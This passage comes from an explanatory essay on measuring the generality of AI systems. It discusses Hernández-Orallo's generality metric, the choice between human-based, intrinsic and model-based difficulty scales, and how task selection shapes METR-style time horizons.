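All three systems score 50% on an ordinary average. System A is the most predictable, because if it solves one task, it also solves every easier one. Difficulty doesn't help predict system B's success, and system C fails at exactly the tasks one would expect it to find easy. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also use a normalised version of generality, on which A scores 1, B 0 and C −1.

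This works only with the exact formula. Dhar and colleagues give a different one, which they present as following the 2021 paper. Their spread measures how widely a system's successes scatter around the average difficulty of those successes. Systems A and C would have the same spread, because each one's successes span five units of difficulty. A system that fails every easy task would therefore count as just as general as one that solves every easy task.

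A generality score has to be reported with a capability score. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018), which proposed an earlier version of the measure, compares an agent that is perfect up to difficulty 5 with one that is perfect up to difficulty 2. Both have infinite generality, but the first can do much more.

The generality measure can detect something that factor analysis misses. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave 23 mazes to 496 people and found no dominant general factor, since no single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variance in the results. Yet the average normalised generality was 0.31, and some people were very general, solving nearly all the mazes up to some difficulty and few beyond it. About 13% of the participants had negative generality, meaning they did worse on easy mazes than their results on hard ones would suggest.

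### Whose difficulty?

Generality doesn't depend on a population of systems, but it does depend on the difficulty scale, which can itself be based on a population's performance. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues distinguish intrinsic difficulty, which comes from the task itself, such as the size of a maze, from extrinsic difficulty, which comes from how others perform on it. Human working time is extrinsic because it depends on which people METR timed.

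Suppose that half the tasks at every level of human difficulty are in text and half are in pictures, and that a model solves all the text tasks and none of the picture tasks. On the human scale, it matches system B, with a generality of 0.20. If we instead rank the tasks by how hard they are for this model, all the text tasks fall in the lower half and all the picture tasks in the upper half. The same answers then match system A, with infinite generality. A person who solves everything up to 5 on the human scale would have a generality of only 0.20 on the model's scale.

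Ranking tasks by a model's own failures would make any system look perfectly general, and it would hide an obvious weakness of this model, which can't deal with pictures. Still, a model may show low generality on a human scale either because its abilities are patchy or because the scale puts the tasks in the wrong order for it. The wide gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is ambiguous in the same way, since a perfectly general model on METR's scale would have no gap.

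Animal research has run into this problem too. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which ten rats had to tell a new smell from smells they had already met. Having more smells to remember was supposed to make the task harder, but most rats did about as well with dozens of smells as with a few. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore doubt that the task tested a limited working memory. Similarly, the number of digits would hardly affect a language model's success on a digit span test if the model copied them from its input.

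An intrinsic scale avoids some of this. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues calculated the difficulty of their letter-series puzzles from the length and running time of the programs that can produce the series. The calculation uses no human results, yet the 48 people who took the test had an average normalised generality of 0.45 on this scale, so it captured a good part of what people find hard. Nobody has a comparable formula for the difficulty of repairing a company's software.

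The choice of tasks can decide a model's time horizon. A model might solve every task of one kind, however long, and no task of another kind, however short. If the first kind makes up 60% of the tasks at every length, the model's horizon is infinite because its success rate never drops to 50%, but at 40% the horizon is zero because the rate never reaches 50%. No real model is this extreme, but *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* notes that human time is a poor guide to AI difficulty for some simple tasks in spatial reasoning and intuitive physics, and for tasks that take people extremely long and AI systems very little time. METR's selection probably favours models somewhat, since most of its longer tasks need no vision, and none of the original ones required a mouse.

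Researchers can instead estimate difficulty from models' own results, as Nguyen and Fithian did and as Epoch AI does for its index. This scale is better for predicting which tasks another model will solve. But it has no natural unit, and it changes with the models in the sample, so a leaderboard full of nearly identical models could change which tasks count as hard. Human time has a unit everyone understands, and it indicates how much work a success would save. An employer deciding what to hand over to a model needs both measures. Writing comments in ten files would have saved METR's maintainers less than five minutes, and the short human time did not predict that the models would fail at it.
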